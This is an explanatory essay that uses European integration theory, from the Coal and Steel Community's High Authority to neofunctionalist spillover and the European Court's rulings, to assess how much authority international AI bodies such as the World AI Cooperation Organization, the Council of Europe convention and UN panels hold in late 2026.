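# What European integration theory predicts about building international AI institutions

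## How European states came to share power, and what the theories try to explain

European integration theory, a branch of political science, tries to explain why European governments, from 1950 onwards, handed some of their powers to common institutions, why they stopped for years at a time, and why they started again. Its scholars were thinking about coal, farm prices and currencies. Their work bears on artificial intelligence because an international body that could inspect AI companies, or order them to stop something, would need powers like those European governments handed over. Very little published work makes that connection directly, so most predictions about AI have to be inferred from what the theories assume about states.

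### From coal and steel to the euro

On 9 May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed that France and Germany put all their coal and steel production under a common "High Authority" whose decisions would bind them both. The stated purpose was to make war between the two countries "materially impossible" (European Union, *Schuman Declaration May 1950*). Any other European country could join. *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009) treats the year of negotiation that followed as a series of political bargains, one of which brought payments for Belgium's coal mines. On 18 April 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community, which came into being in 1952.

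A plan for a common army, the European Defence Community, failed in 1954. In 1957 the six signed the two Treaties of Rome, which created the European Economic Community, a common market for goods in general, and Euratom, a body for civil nuclear energy. For some years the Economic Community's executive, the Commission, gained tasks. Then in 1965 President Charles de Gaulle pulled French ministers out of the Council, where the governments vote. *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005) credits him with stopping both the growth of the Commission's authority and the planned shift to majority voting.

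Diez and Wiener report in *Introducing the Mosaic of Integration Theory* that writers often call the 1970s the "doldrum years", though some disagree, arguing that the members' legal systems kept growing together while the politics stood still. The Single European Act of 1986 ended the lull, as governments agreed to settle most rules for a single market by majority vote. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, created the European Union and committed most of its members to a common currency, the euro, which arrived in 1999. In 2005, Ruggie and colleagues called the euro a "quiet yet historic success".

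Four years later the debt crisis began, and for a while it was unclear whether the currency would survive. A dispute over refugees followed in 2015, then Britain's vote to leave in 2016, the pandemic, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Union lost Britain, but in some fields, such as bank supervision and joint borrowing, it now has more common power than it had before these crises.

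### What the High Authority could order

The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) set up four organs. The High Authority was the executive and had nine members, no more than two from any one country. They served six-year terms, decided by majority and could not take instructions from any government. A Council of ministers, one from each government, had to agree to the more drastic measures. An Assembly of 78 delegates from the member countries could force the whole High Authority to resign by a two-thirds vote, though only over its annual report. A Court of seven judges could annul the High Authority's decisions, and both states and companies could bring cases there.

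The big producers had some protection, because an ordinary majority in the Council counted only if it included a country that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value. In practice, this meant France or West Germany.

What set the High Authority apart from earlier international bodies was that it dealt with companies directly, without going through their governments.

| What it could order a company to do | Whose consent it needed | Penalty for disobeying |
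|---|---|---|
| Hand over information and submit to checks | Nobody's | Up to 1% of annual turnover, plus daily penalties |
| Pay a levy on production | Nobody's up to 1% of average product value; two-thirds of the Council above that | A surcharge of up to 5% for each quarter of delay |
| Keep to a production quota during a "manifest crisis" | The Council's | Up to the value of the irregular output |
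| Respect a maximum or minimum price | Nobody's, though it had to consult the Council | Up to twice the value of the irregular sales |
| Give up a cartel | Nobody's | Up to double the turnover on the products concerned |

Its inspectors had the same rights on a member's territory as that country's own tax officials. National authorities had to collect its fines after checking only that the document was genuine, and nobody but the Court could suspend collection. The most important entry in the table turned out to be the Council's consent to quotas, which the ministers withheld in the coal crisis of 1959.

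The treaty also placed obligations on governments, abolishing their tariffs, import quotas and subsidies on coal and steel. But the High Authority had much weaker powers when a government broke the rules, and the procedure included no fines. It could record the breach in a formal decision and set a deadline, and the government could appeal to the Court. If the government lost and still did nothing, the High Authority could, with the approval of two-thirds of the Council, withhold money it owed that state or let the other members take countermeasures. If those measures also failed, the matter went before the Council.

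So the same treaty contained both kinds of commitment. A steel company's duty to pay was enforceable because a national official would collect the money. A government's duty to drop its subsidies was legally binding, but it was backed by some pressure from neighbouring countries and little else. Hooghe (2017) separates legal force from enforcement when measuring the authority of international organisations, assessing how binding their decisions are separately from how they handle disputes.

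An AI agency on the same pattern could fine a company that lied about how it had trained a model, but it could do little to a government that shielded the company. This is an inference from the treaty's text, which was written for the steel industry.

### Monnet's method

The plan came from Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning office and wrote the first draft in April 1950 with a law professor, Paul Reuter, and a colleague, Étienne Hirsch. In *Uniting Men*, a set of extracts from his memoirs, Monnet explains why he chose coal and steel. Germany wanted to raise its steel output from eleven to fourteen million tonnes, and he expected France to object, the Americans to insist, and France to give in. Earlier attempts to restrain Germany had all relied on the rights of the victor, and all had failed. Coal and steel were the basis of industrial strength and the raw material of weapons,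 and the deposits lay on both sides of the border. If the two countries ran these industries together, he thought, Germany would be free of one-sided controls and France could stop fearing German industry.

Ruggie and colleagues add the more practical reason that coal and steel were both in decline, and a joint scheme offered a way to spread the cost of adjustment. The AI industry is not in decline, so this reason does not apply to it.

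Monnet's first draft described its aim as a breach in national sovereignty "narrow enough to secure consent" but deep enough to open the way to unity. Later versions dropped that sentence. The public declaration proposed acting on "one limited but decisive point", and this is the core of what people now call the Monnet method, which is to begin with one concrete sector, small enough for governments to risk and important enough to change how they deal with each other. This was less stealthy than it may sound, since the same declaration explicitly called the scheme a first step towards a European federation. The memoirs are also a participant's account from more than 25 years later, and Monnet admits that he could no longer tell which of the three men had contributed what.

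Monnet also wanted a body that could make decisions over a member's objection. He had been deputy secretary-general of the League of Nations, the interwar peace organisation, whose Council could act only if every member agreed. *Jean Monnet*, an essay on his career as a solver of coordination problems, repeats his story of a League debate on raw materials. The Italian delegate argued at length for a decision. The debate ended when Lord Balfour, who had seemed to be asleep, got up, said that His Majesty's Government was against, and went back to his doze.

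He also wanted governments to accept such a body in principle before they discussed details. Otherwise, the essay argues, each government would have withheld its consent to win concessions in the technical talks, until little of the principle remained. The method produced a stronger institution but left out a major potential member, because Britain refused the condition.

Another drawback was who took part. *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (Schmitter, 2002) describes the method as dealings among a privileged group of senior national officials, Commission staff and business representatives. Institutions that might have represented ordinary citizens were left out from the start and later found it hard to get in.

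### Integration, pooling, delegation, scope and level

Integration is the process by which states move decisions to common institutions whose rules bind them. After 1952, for example, the High Authority, rather than the government in Bonn, might limit what a German mill could charge for steel. Ernst Haas, the American political scientist who founded the academic study of integration, gave a definition in 1958 that also requires political actors to shift their loyalties and expectations to the new centre. Diez and Wiener present his definition alongside the narrower one. The narrower definition is more useful for AI bodies, since hardly anyone expects people to feel loyal to an inspectorate.

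A supranational body is an institution that can decide or enforce without the consent of every member government. The High Authority is the model case, and the 1951 treaty obliged governments to respect the "supranational character" of its members' work. The *Merger Treaty* replaced the High Authority and the executives of the other two Communities with a single Commission. The consolidated text in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (2013) shows that by 1997 the article on independence no longer used the word "supranational" but still barred members from taking instructions.

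States can give up control in two ways, pooling and delegation. Pooling means that governments decide jointly by a vote that can bind those who lose it, as when the EU's Council adopts a market rule by majority. Each government then risks being outvoted. Delegation means that governments give powers to an independent body, such as the Commission, the European Central Bank or the Court of Justice, which may then pursue its own agenda.

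Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, scored 72 organisations on both measures for 2010 and found almost no correlation between them (0.02). The EU had the most delegation, while the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had the most pooling. The International Maritime Organization decides by majority but gives its staff little beyond secretarial work. The Andean Community in South America has a secretariat that can take members to court, but every government keeps its veto. Abbott and Biersteker (2024), in *Soft Pooling*, look at informal groupings of states, which can organise collective decisions without any delegation.

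In the same data, organisations with many members tend to have more delegation and more pooling. But the wider the range of subjects an organisation covers, the more its members delegate and the less they pool, because a broad remit is more likely to include an issue that would lose a government votes at home. If this pattern holds for AI, governments might accept majority voting sooner in a body that only tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) than in one responsible for AI in general. Hooghe and Marks do not discuss AI, and a pattern across organisations in a single year is modest support for a forecast about a new one.

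Scope is the range of subjects a body covers, and level is how much authority it has over them. Schmitter treats these as the two things a theory of integration has to explain, and warns that they do not always change together. The Coal and Steel Community had a narrow scope and a high level. EU foreign policy is roughly the reverse, since it covers most of the world but national governments keep control of the decisions. An institution can therefore take on new subjects for years without gaining any authority over them. Börzel (2005), however, uses "scope" for the procedures by which Europe takes decisions, which is closer to what Schmitter means by level.

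### What the theories disagree about

The theories disagree about who drives integration, what deepens it, and what stops it. The question of who drives it has divided scholars since the 1950s. According to *Theorising European integration* (2024), a survey of the literature, one camp still credits the officials of the common institutions, together with experts and interest groups, and the other credits national leaders bargaining in the Council. They disagree, for example, about the Single European Act. Some scholars see it as a deal among governments that reflected what each of them wanted, while others point to the Commission and the European Round Table of Industrialists, a lobby of large companies.

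In 1943, David Mitrany set out functionalism, the theory that specialised international bodies run by experts can gradually tie states together and make war less likely.

Neofunctionalism, Haas's revision of functionalism, holds that integration in one field creates pressure to integrate further, an effect called spillover, and that officials and interest groups promote this further integration.

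According to intergovernmentalism, national governments stay in charge throughout. In its liberal version, which Andrew Moravcsik developed in the 1990s, governments bargain for what powerful interests at home want and give up powers to ensure that everyone keeps to the bargain.

Postfunctionalism holds that once integration becomes a matter of open party conflict, which scholars call politicisation, national identity limits how far governments can go.

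A related argument is that governments are least willing to share core state powers, meaning armies, police, taxation, borders and public administration.

Another view is that states accept common authority when a threat or crisis outside the institutions makes acting alone too dangerous.

Most of these theories grew out of a single case, and Schmitter complains that almost all of them are theories of European integration only and offer little explanation of why integration fails to happen or is reversed. He defends neofunctionalism, the theory people most often accuse of predicting endless growth, but he describes the normal result of international cooperation as "encapsulation", in which a self-contained service organisation takes on no new tasks and leaves its members as sovereign as before.

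## How much authority international AI bodies have in late 2026

Governments have set up several international arrangements for AI since 2024, but none can demand an AI developer's records, inspect its premises or fine it, as the High Authority could with steel companies. Most resemble the self-contained service organisations that Schmitter considers the normal result of international cooperation, and some are looser.

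### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest of these bodies, and on paper the most substantial, is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, but not the United States. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony.

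Eight more governments signed two weeks later. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) lists Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

After signing a treaty of this kind, each state normally has to approve it at home. China was the first to do so, when the standing committee of its legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). Russia's government approved it next, and the prime minister's decree told the foreign ministry to notify China (Казаков, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026), so China is presumably collecting the approvals. Two approvals in four months is not slow by historical standards, since the six founders of the Coal and Steel Community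 needed fifteen months to bring their treaty into force. In November EconoTimes described WAICO as still preparing for full operations.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization". Such organisations can usually hire staff, own property and sign contracts in their own name, but they cannot necessarily overrule a member. WAICO's tasks suggest a modest role. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's three main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. China emphasises helping poorer countries build their AI capabilities. None of these tasks involves testing frontier models or restricting what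 their developers do.

Standards are the closest WAICO comes to making rules. If member countries wrote a WAICO standard into their laws, companies would have to follow it to sell there. But the obligation would come from national law, such as Vietnam's or Indonesia's, and each government could decide whether to adopt the standard.

Neither Xinhua nor RCC gives a voting rule, names any organs or states how many approvals will bring the agreement into force. The voting rule matters most for the theories. If WAICO decides by consensus, China and every other member has a veto, and members pool no authority. If it decides by majority, China could be outvoted in an organisation it founded and hosts. Hooghe and Marks found that majority voting tends to go with a large membership but not with a broad remit. WAICO has both, so this pattern does not settle which rule to expect. The 1951 treaty dealt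 with a similar problem by requiring that an ordinary majority include a big producer. One might expect China to want similar protection, but this is an inference from the European case, and the published accounts do not report it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, wrote a treaty on AI without creating a new organisation to run it. It adopted the treaty, a framework convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty opened for signature that September, and JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) called it the first legally binding global treaty on AI. The first signatories included the EU, Britain, the United States, Israel, Norway and Georgia. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed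 in 2025. China has not joined. Georgia has now signed both this convention and the Shanghai agreement.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is legally binding, but it requires less than that term suggests. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Those states must ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For other companies, including frontier developers in most of their business, each government chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures".

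The convention does little to address the risks of training a very capable model, or of a company keeping one for its own use. It exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The strongest measure it mentions is a ban or moratorium on certain uses. Governments must assess whether they need one, but each decides for itself.

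The states that join will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret and apply the convention. Each state must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that, but no outside inspectors check the reports. Members that disagree about what the convention requires are supposed to negotiate, and the Council of Europe's human rights court gets no new role. Every party must accept an amendment for it to take effect, and any party can leave at about three months' notice. These arrangements are weaker even than the High Authority's procedure against governments. The High Authority could at least record a breach in a formal decision. If the government neither complied nor won an appeal to the Court of Justice, the High Authority could withhold money with the approval of the Council of Ministers.

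### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has created two AI bodies, one for evidence and one for discussion. General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025 sets out their terms of reference (*Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025, in Russian). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual report that is supposed to be relevant to policy without recommending any particular policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all UN members, with the first planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Each meeting ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Neither body deals with military AI.

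The panel published preliminary findings in July 2026. The summary, the United Nations' *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), promises to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism, and describes AI's potential benefits as enormous. Governments may find such an assessment useful, and a shared account of the facts could make later negotiations easier. But the panel cannot require companies to give it data, so its knowledge of the most advanced models depends on what developers publish or choose to share.

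The panel's appointment also shows why a voting rule alone is a poor guide to authority. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The decision resembled pooling because a majority overrode the country with most of the leading AI companies, but the losing side only had to accept that the panel exists. The United States did not have to change anything it was doing, because the panel could only write reports.

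### The safety institutes and the US-China dialogue

The international network of AI safety institutes links government bodies that test advanced models. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. The network is meant to share research, compare testing methods and work towards common guidance. In December 2025 its members changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. It has no treaty and no voting rule that would let a majority of members bind the rest.

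The members' own powers differ a lot. Several institutes see models before release only because companies have agreed to it. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers, but that power comes from the EU's AI Act and applies only to companies active in the EU market. If a company refused to let the British institute test a model, neither the network nor the other nine members acting together could order it to cooperate.

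At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China took up AI in a government-to-government dialogue, with a proposed channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. This arrangement has the fewest members and no organisation behind it, but it may matter more than some of the larger ones because it connects the two governments whose companies build most of the leading models. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar commitment in 1971, when they agreed to inform each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. They created no joint body, and each side still decided for itself whether an incident had occurred.

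A government usually knows when something has gone wrong with its own nuclear weapons, but it may not know about an AI incident inside a private company. An AI channel would therefore also depend on laws in each country that require developers to report incidents.

### Compared with the High Authority

The table sets these bodies beside the Coal and Steel Community as it stood in 1952, using the distinction between scope, pooling and delegation.

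| Body | Scope | Pooling | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and Steel Community, 1952 | Narrow: two industries | Moderate: ministers settled some questions by majority | High: the High Authority could inspect, tax and fine companies |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Broad: standards, access to AI, open-source development | Unclear: no published voting rule in the reports of its founding | Apparently low: no reported power over members or companies |
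| Council of Europe convention | Broad, but without defence and with most research exempt | Very low: every party must accept an amendment | Very low: a conference of governments that makes recommendations |
| UN scientific panel | Broad: evidence on non-military AI | Low: a majority appoints the experts but binds nobody to their findings | Low: experts write independently but cannot prescribe |
| UN Global Dialogue | Broad: non-military AI governance | None | None beyond the co-chairs' summary |
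| Network of safety institutes | Narrow: testing and measurement | None | None |
| US-China dialogue | Narrow so far: incident notification is the main proposal | None | None |

Most of the AI bodies are the opposite of the narrow but powerful institution Monnet wanted. The Shanghai organisation, the convention and the UN bodies cover AI in general and have very little authority over any part of it. The two exceptions, the network and the US-China dialogue, are narrow enough to count as "one limited but decisive point", but they lack the other half of Monnet's method, an independent body that can make decisions over a member's objection.

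The other big difference is membership. France and West Germany, the two countries whose rivalry the Coal and Steel Community was meant to contain, both belonged to it and were subject to its High Authority. The United States and China sit together only in the UN's bodies and in their own bilateral dialogue, and neither has given up any control in them. Of the two, only China belongs to WAICO and only the United States has signed the convention.

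WAICO might add twenty members, or begin work on standards for AI agents, and still be unable to make anyone follow its standards. Common authority over AI would increase if, for example, a WAICO standard applied to members that had voted against it, or if the United States and China let a third party check whether they had reported every incident. Either change would be good evidence for a theory that had predicted it.

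### Who can compel a developer or its government

Apart from the Coal and Steel Community, none of the bodies in the table can bind a frontier developer against its will, or a government in the full sense. A state that ratifies the Council of Europe's convention takes on legal duties once the convention is in force. It may later find them inconvenient, but it chose to accept them and can leave. The Shanghai agreement presumably creates some duties for WAICO's members too, such as paying contributions, but the reports of WAICO's founding don't indicate any penalties for neglecting them.

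National authorities still hold the power to compel developers, as does the Commission in Europe, which can fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. Suppose a developer in California refused to hand over its safety test results. The UN panel could mention the refusal in its report, and the safety institutes could repeat their request. American authorities could force the company to comply if US law allowed it, and the Commission could demand information about a model on the European market. WAICO would have no say, since the United States is not a member. If the developer were Chinese, the Chinese government, which hosts WAICO, would have plenty of power over the company under its own national authority, but no other WAICO member could make the government use that power.

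## The view that integration spreads from one sector to the next

The Treaty of Rome set up an Economic Community with six members and limited powers. Half a century later, its successor was making rules on air travel, asylum and medical treatment abroad. Neofunctionalism is the theory that covers most fully how a body with a small task ends up with a large one, so it is the obvious source of reasons to think today's weak AI bodies might grow.

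Haas set out the theory in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the Coal and Steel Community. Leon Lindberg, another American political scientist, applied a more cautious version to the Economic Community in 1963, and Schmitter, a former student of Haas, began revising the theory at the end of the 1960s. *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) traces how its claims changed.

### Haas's break with Mitrany

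Mitrany hoped to avoid politics by having experts from several countries run services together, such as a river or a postal service. The task would determine what kind of organisation they needed, leaving politicians little to fight about. In Schmitter's summary, the people who benefited would become loyal to the common bodies, which would make further cooperation easier. Eventually that loyalty would outweigh their loyalty to their own governments.

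Haas kept the idea of starting with technical tasks, but he did not believe that usefulness alone would make an organisation grow. He argued that it grows because particular people want it to and have the influence to push for it. Steel firms, trade unions, party leaders and the organisation's own officials all pursue their own interests, and at some point enough of them find that they can get more from the common institutions than from their own government. Hart writes in the biographical entry *Haas, Ernst B* that Haas let politics push the process "forward, backward, and around".

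To judge whether an AI testing body would gain authority, a functionalist would ask how well it tests and whether the public relies on it. A neofunctionalist would ask which companies save money because of it and whether its staff can put proposals to ministers.

In Haas's theory, none of the actors has to want a united Europe. He assumed that politicians work under deadlines, have a poor idea of where their decisions will lead, and use each decision to fix problems left by the last. Public opinion played little part in the theory. Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold later wrote of a "permissive consensus", meaning that voters vaguely approved of integration and left it to the people in charge.

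### Three kinds of spillover

Haas used the word "spillover" both for further integration and for the force behind it. Later writers distinguished functional, political and cultivated spillover, which differ mainly in who pushes for integration.

Functional spillover arises because sectors depend on each other. When governments integrate one sector, such as coal and steel, it still relies on others, such as rail freight, that follow national rules. A common market in steel achieves little if each railway can charge more to carry foreign steel. The governments must then either accept that the first project will fall short or bring transport under common rules too. Transport in turn depends on other sectors, so the same choice can arise again.

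The single market produced a larger case. Its members had promised free movement of people, which meant removing checks at their shared borders. Anyone admitted to one country could then travel on to the others, so each government began to care about its neighbours' visas, asylum decisions and policing, and all three became subjects of common policy. Niemann and Schmitter add that borders inside Europe had always been porous, so removing the checks may have made less difference than officials believed. The Commission and the governments repeated the argument that open borders required common policies until hardly anyone questioned it. Functional pressure therefore works only if decision-makers find the link between two sectors convincing, and they may find it more convincing than the facts warrant.

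Integrating more subjects also creates more possible links between them. With *n* subjects there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four subjects give six pairs and eight give 28. The political scientist Paul Pierson used this arithmetic to show how the potential for spillover grows as integration advances. The number of pairs is an upper limit on the number of links, since many pairs have little to do with each other.

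Governments can also foresee spillover and refuse the first step. In the negotiations over the 1997 Amsterdam Treaty, several governments saw advantages in letting the Community handle trade in services for them. But some feared that the Commission would use this power to regulate services inside their countries, and the Council's lawyers thought this likely. The governments rejected the proposal, partly for that reason. The same could easily happen with AI. A government that expects shared testing to lead to a foreign veto over its companies' models has a reason to refuse the testing, even if testing alone would suit it.

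Political spillover is driven by national elites, above all companies, unions and civil servants. By dealing with the common institution, they discover that it can solve a problem their own government cannot. They start to spend time and money on influencing it, then press their governments to give it more to do. The usual example is the single market programme of the 1980s, for which the European Round Table of Industrialists campaigned. Firms that sold all over the Community could easily see the benefit of one rulebook instead of twelve, and growing foreign competition made the matter more urgent.

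Lindberg was more interested in the civil servants. The Community's working groups brought thousands of national officials into regular contact with each other and the Commission, and he expected them to start looking for shared solutions instead of defending fixed national positions. Later research has found that officials in these groups do develop a team spirit, but it takes time and trust, and it weakens once their subject becomes politically contentious. Their own ministries often still influence them more than the group does.

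Companies do not always lobby, either. Few interest groups pushed for PHARE, the Community's aid programme for eastern Europe, partly because its procedures were so complicated that the groups could not work out where to start.

In cultivated spillover, the common institution's own staff work to spread integration. Haas thought that governments bargaining by themselves tend to settle for whatever the least willing of them will accept. A mediator such as the Commission can instead combine related subjects into a package in which each government gives something up and gets something back. He called this "upgrading common interests". The Commission's officials also had their own reason to seek such packages, because new tasks brought them new powers.

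The Commission also built up its own supporters. According to Sandholtz and Stone Sweet's *Neo-functionalism and Supranational Governance*, in the 1980s the Commission gathered the leading information technology companies in a round table, which helped it design European research programmes and then lobbied for them. In telecommunications and air transport, the Commission secured earlier and more far-reaching liberalisation than the governments would have agreed to on their own.

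The Commission's record is uneven, though. In the dispute over trade in services, it barely affected the result because it was internally divided, had few allies in business and asked for too much. Schmitter concedes that it only sporadically played the active part Haas had assigned it, depending on who its president was and how much support he had from important governments.

### What can happen instead of spillover

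At first Haas considered spillover more or less automatic. He expected a European political community to emerge before the end of the Rome treaty's twelve-year transition period, but within a few years he had stopped predicting an end point. Lindberg added that the common institution's task had to depend on other policy areas and that governments had to be willing to continue integrating. The second condition weakens the theory considerably, because a defender could blame almost any failure on a lack of will.

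Schmitter treated spillover as one of several possible outcomes. In his model, an institution goes through repeated crises. These may come because it has not delivered what its members expected, because some members think others benefit too much, or because of an outside shock. In each crisis, the members have to reconsider the institution's scope and level. His original scheme also included a move called retrenching, which Stumpf, in *The further development of Neofunctionalism*, describes as closer joint deliberation combined with a withdrawal of the institutions. The table applies the scheme to an imaginary agency that runs compulsory tests on AI models.

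| Outcome | Scope | Level | What it would mean for the testing agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Wider | Higher | It also writes safety standards and can fine companies that ignore them |
| Spill-around | Wider, but through separate bodies | Unchanged | Governments create other bodies for chips and for incidents, each without power over its members |
| Build-up | Unchanged | Higher | It still only runs tests, but can now demand training records |
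| Retrench | Narrower | Higher | It stops testing for bias and gets stronger powers over tests for hacking ability |
| Muddle-about | Unchanged or wider | Unchanged or lower | It holds discussions on every AI topic while its test results become advisory |
| Encapsulation | Unchanged | Unchanged | It runs the same kinds of test for twenty years |
| Spillback | Narrower, unchanged at most | Lower, unchanged at most | It loses some of its tests, its power to compel them, or both |

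Of these, spill-around is closest to AI governance today, which has separate bodies for standards, evidence, discussion and testing. Schmitter calls it an especially easy strategy because governments can usually find another uncontroversial subject to cooperate on. But he had in mind a single group of member states, whereas different and partly rival groups founded the AI bodies.

He regards encapsulation as the normal result. It becomes less likely only if an institution survives its early crises and its rules begin to shape what companies and governments do. After that, he expects spillover to happen more often, but few organisations outside western Europe have reached that stage.

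He also predicts that members who think they are getting a fair share of the benefits will leave an institution as it is. Those who are somewhat dissatisfied will ask for more common authority to fix the problem, and those who are very dissatisfied will try to pull back. If he is right, an AI testing network that satisfied all its members would not expand beyond testing.

### Traders, judges and rules

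In the 1990s Wayne Sandholtz and Alec Stone Sweet rebuilt the theory around cross-border trade and courts. They set out to explain the growth of the EU's capacity to make, interpret and enforce rules, which they call supranational governance. This is easier to observe than whether people become loyal to Europe, a question they left open.

In this account, each step of integration creates demand for the next. A firm that sells abroad runs into a national rule that costs it money, so it lobbies the Commission or goes to court. If it succeeds, the rule is removed or a common rule replaces it, and trade grows. More firms then run into the remaining obstacles, which become worth suing over. After the Community abolished tariffs, for instance, companies began to notice how much differences in product standards were costing them.

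Two early judgments of the European Court of Justice made the loop possible. In 1960 the Dutch transport firm Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged it a duty of 8%, up from 3% when the Treaty of Rome took effect. The treaty forbade governments to raise such duties but had no explicit provision for companies to challenge an increase. In 1963 the Court held that firms and citizens could rely on this article of the treaty directly in national courts, a principle that lawyers call direct effect.

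The next year's case, *Costa v ENEL*, began with an unpaid electricity bill. Flaminio Costa, a lawyer in Milan, argued that Italy's nationalisation of its power companies broke the treaty. The Italian government pointed out that the nationalisation law was newer than the law that had approved the treaty, and Italian courts normally applied the newer law. The Court ruled that Community law prevailed over national law, including laws passed later. This principle is known as supremacy.

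Sandholtz and Stone Sweet stress that the treaty did not expressly authorise either doctrine and that governments had argued against both. The two judgments did much to solve a problem the Coal and Steel treaty had left open, which was how to make a government comply. After 1964 an importer could sue the state in its own courts, and governments generally obey their own courts.

The governments could hardly undo the Court's judgments, because changing the treaty required all of them to agree. The veto that let each government block new commitments also let any one of them block an attempt to reverse a judgment.

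The Court then extended its rulings from tariffs to other trade barriers. In the *Dassonville* case of 1974, about Scotch whisky that a Belgian firm had bought in France, it prohibited nearly any national trading rule that could hinder trade between members. Five years later, in *Cassis de Dijon*, West Germany tried to keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur because it contained too little alcohol. The Court decided that a product lawfully on sale in one member country should normally be allowed into the rest. The Commission turned this into a policy of mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's standards and write common ones only where they must.

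Neil Fligstein and Stone Sweet tested the loop statistically in *Constructing Markets and Polities* (2002). They collected figures covering the life of the Community on trade between its members, cases that national courts referred to the European Court, Community directives and regulations, and the number of European lobby groups, and estimated how each affected the others. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet summarise the results as showing that traders, lobbyists, legislators and judges had become linked in a self-reinforcing system. The relationships changed around 1970, partly because of the Court's new doctrines, and again in the mid-1980s, partly because of its supervision of whether governments were obeying market rules. An earlier paper by Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell had found that trade became less important over time as a cause of litigation, while the growing body of Community rules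 became more important.

These results are important, but they describe one organisation over about four decades in which most of the quantities were rising. Trade between rich countries would have grown a good deal without the Court. Clifford Carrubba and Lacey Murrah (2005) instead compared countries to explain why courts in some refer more cases than courts in others, and their study also supports the link with trade. The economists Jean-Yves Pitarakis and George Tridimas (2003) found that the legal system had increased trade within the Community as a share of economic activity, but they did not think this supported neofunctionalism. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet think it does, because Haas had expected common institutions to stimulate exchange.

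The comparison between sectors is probably the most useful part for AI. Common rules came early and lobby groups moved to Brussels in sectors where cross-border business was large and growing, while sectors with little of it had fewer rules and disputes.

### The 1970s and Haas's retraction

For a long time most scholars thought events had refuted the theory. De Gaulle boycotted the Council, and then growth slowed, unemployment rose and several ambitious plans failed in the early 1970s. Critics concluded that spillover was a "fair weather" process, which depended on economic growth that left every member better off.

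In *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory* (1975), Haas called the existing theories "obsolete in Western Europe". The effect on the field was drastic. Ruggie and colleagues report that of the ten contributors to a major 1971 volume on integration theory, only one was still writing about the subject ten years later. They attribute Haas's loss of faith to de Gaulle.

Haas's argument in the book itself was somewhat different. He thought economic interdependence and the new problems of rich societies had outgrown Europe, so governments would look for solutions at a wider level and the drive for regional integration would fade. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet point out that his own evidence was less pessimistic than his title suggests. It showed that the Community's scope had grown since its foundation, while its level of authority had risen in some respects, fallen in others, and stayed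 about the same overall.

Their main reply is that people overlooked the integration that continued while ministers were deadlocked. Trade within the Community, court cases, legislation and the number of lobby groups all kept rising. The rulings in *Dassonville* and *Cassis de Dijon* both date from the supposedly stagnant decade. They also think Haas misjudged the effect of global competition, which in the 1980s gave European governments a reason to complete the single market. Haas eventually changed his mind. In an introduction to a new edition of *The Uniting of Europe*, which he finished weeks before his death in 2003, he judged that the neofunctionalist tradition was "no longer obsolescent".

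The facts of the 1970s strongly favor the defenders. It is more doubtful that those facts vindicate Haas, because the Court drove much of the integration in that period and early neofunctionalists had paid it little attention. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet treat the Court as another supranational body that expands its own authority, which fits the theory well. Schmitter is less sure. He argues that the Court's success depended on a shared legal profession and deep respect for the rule of law in each member state, rather than on economic interdependence. If he is right, trade between countries that lack such a profession and such respect for law would not set off the same loop.

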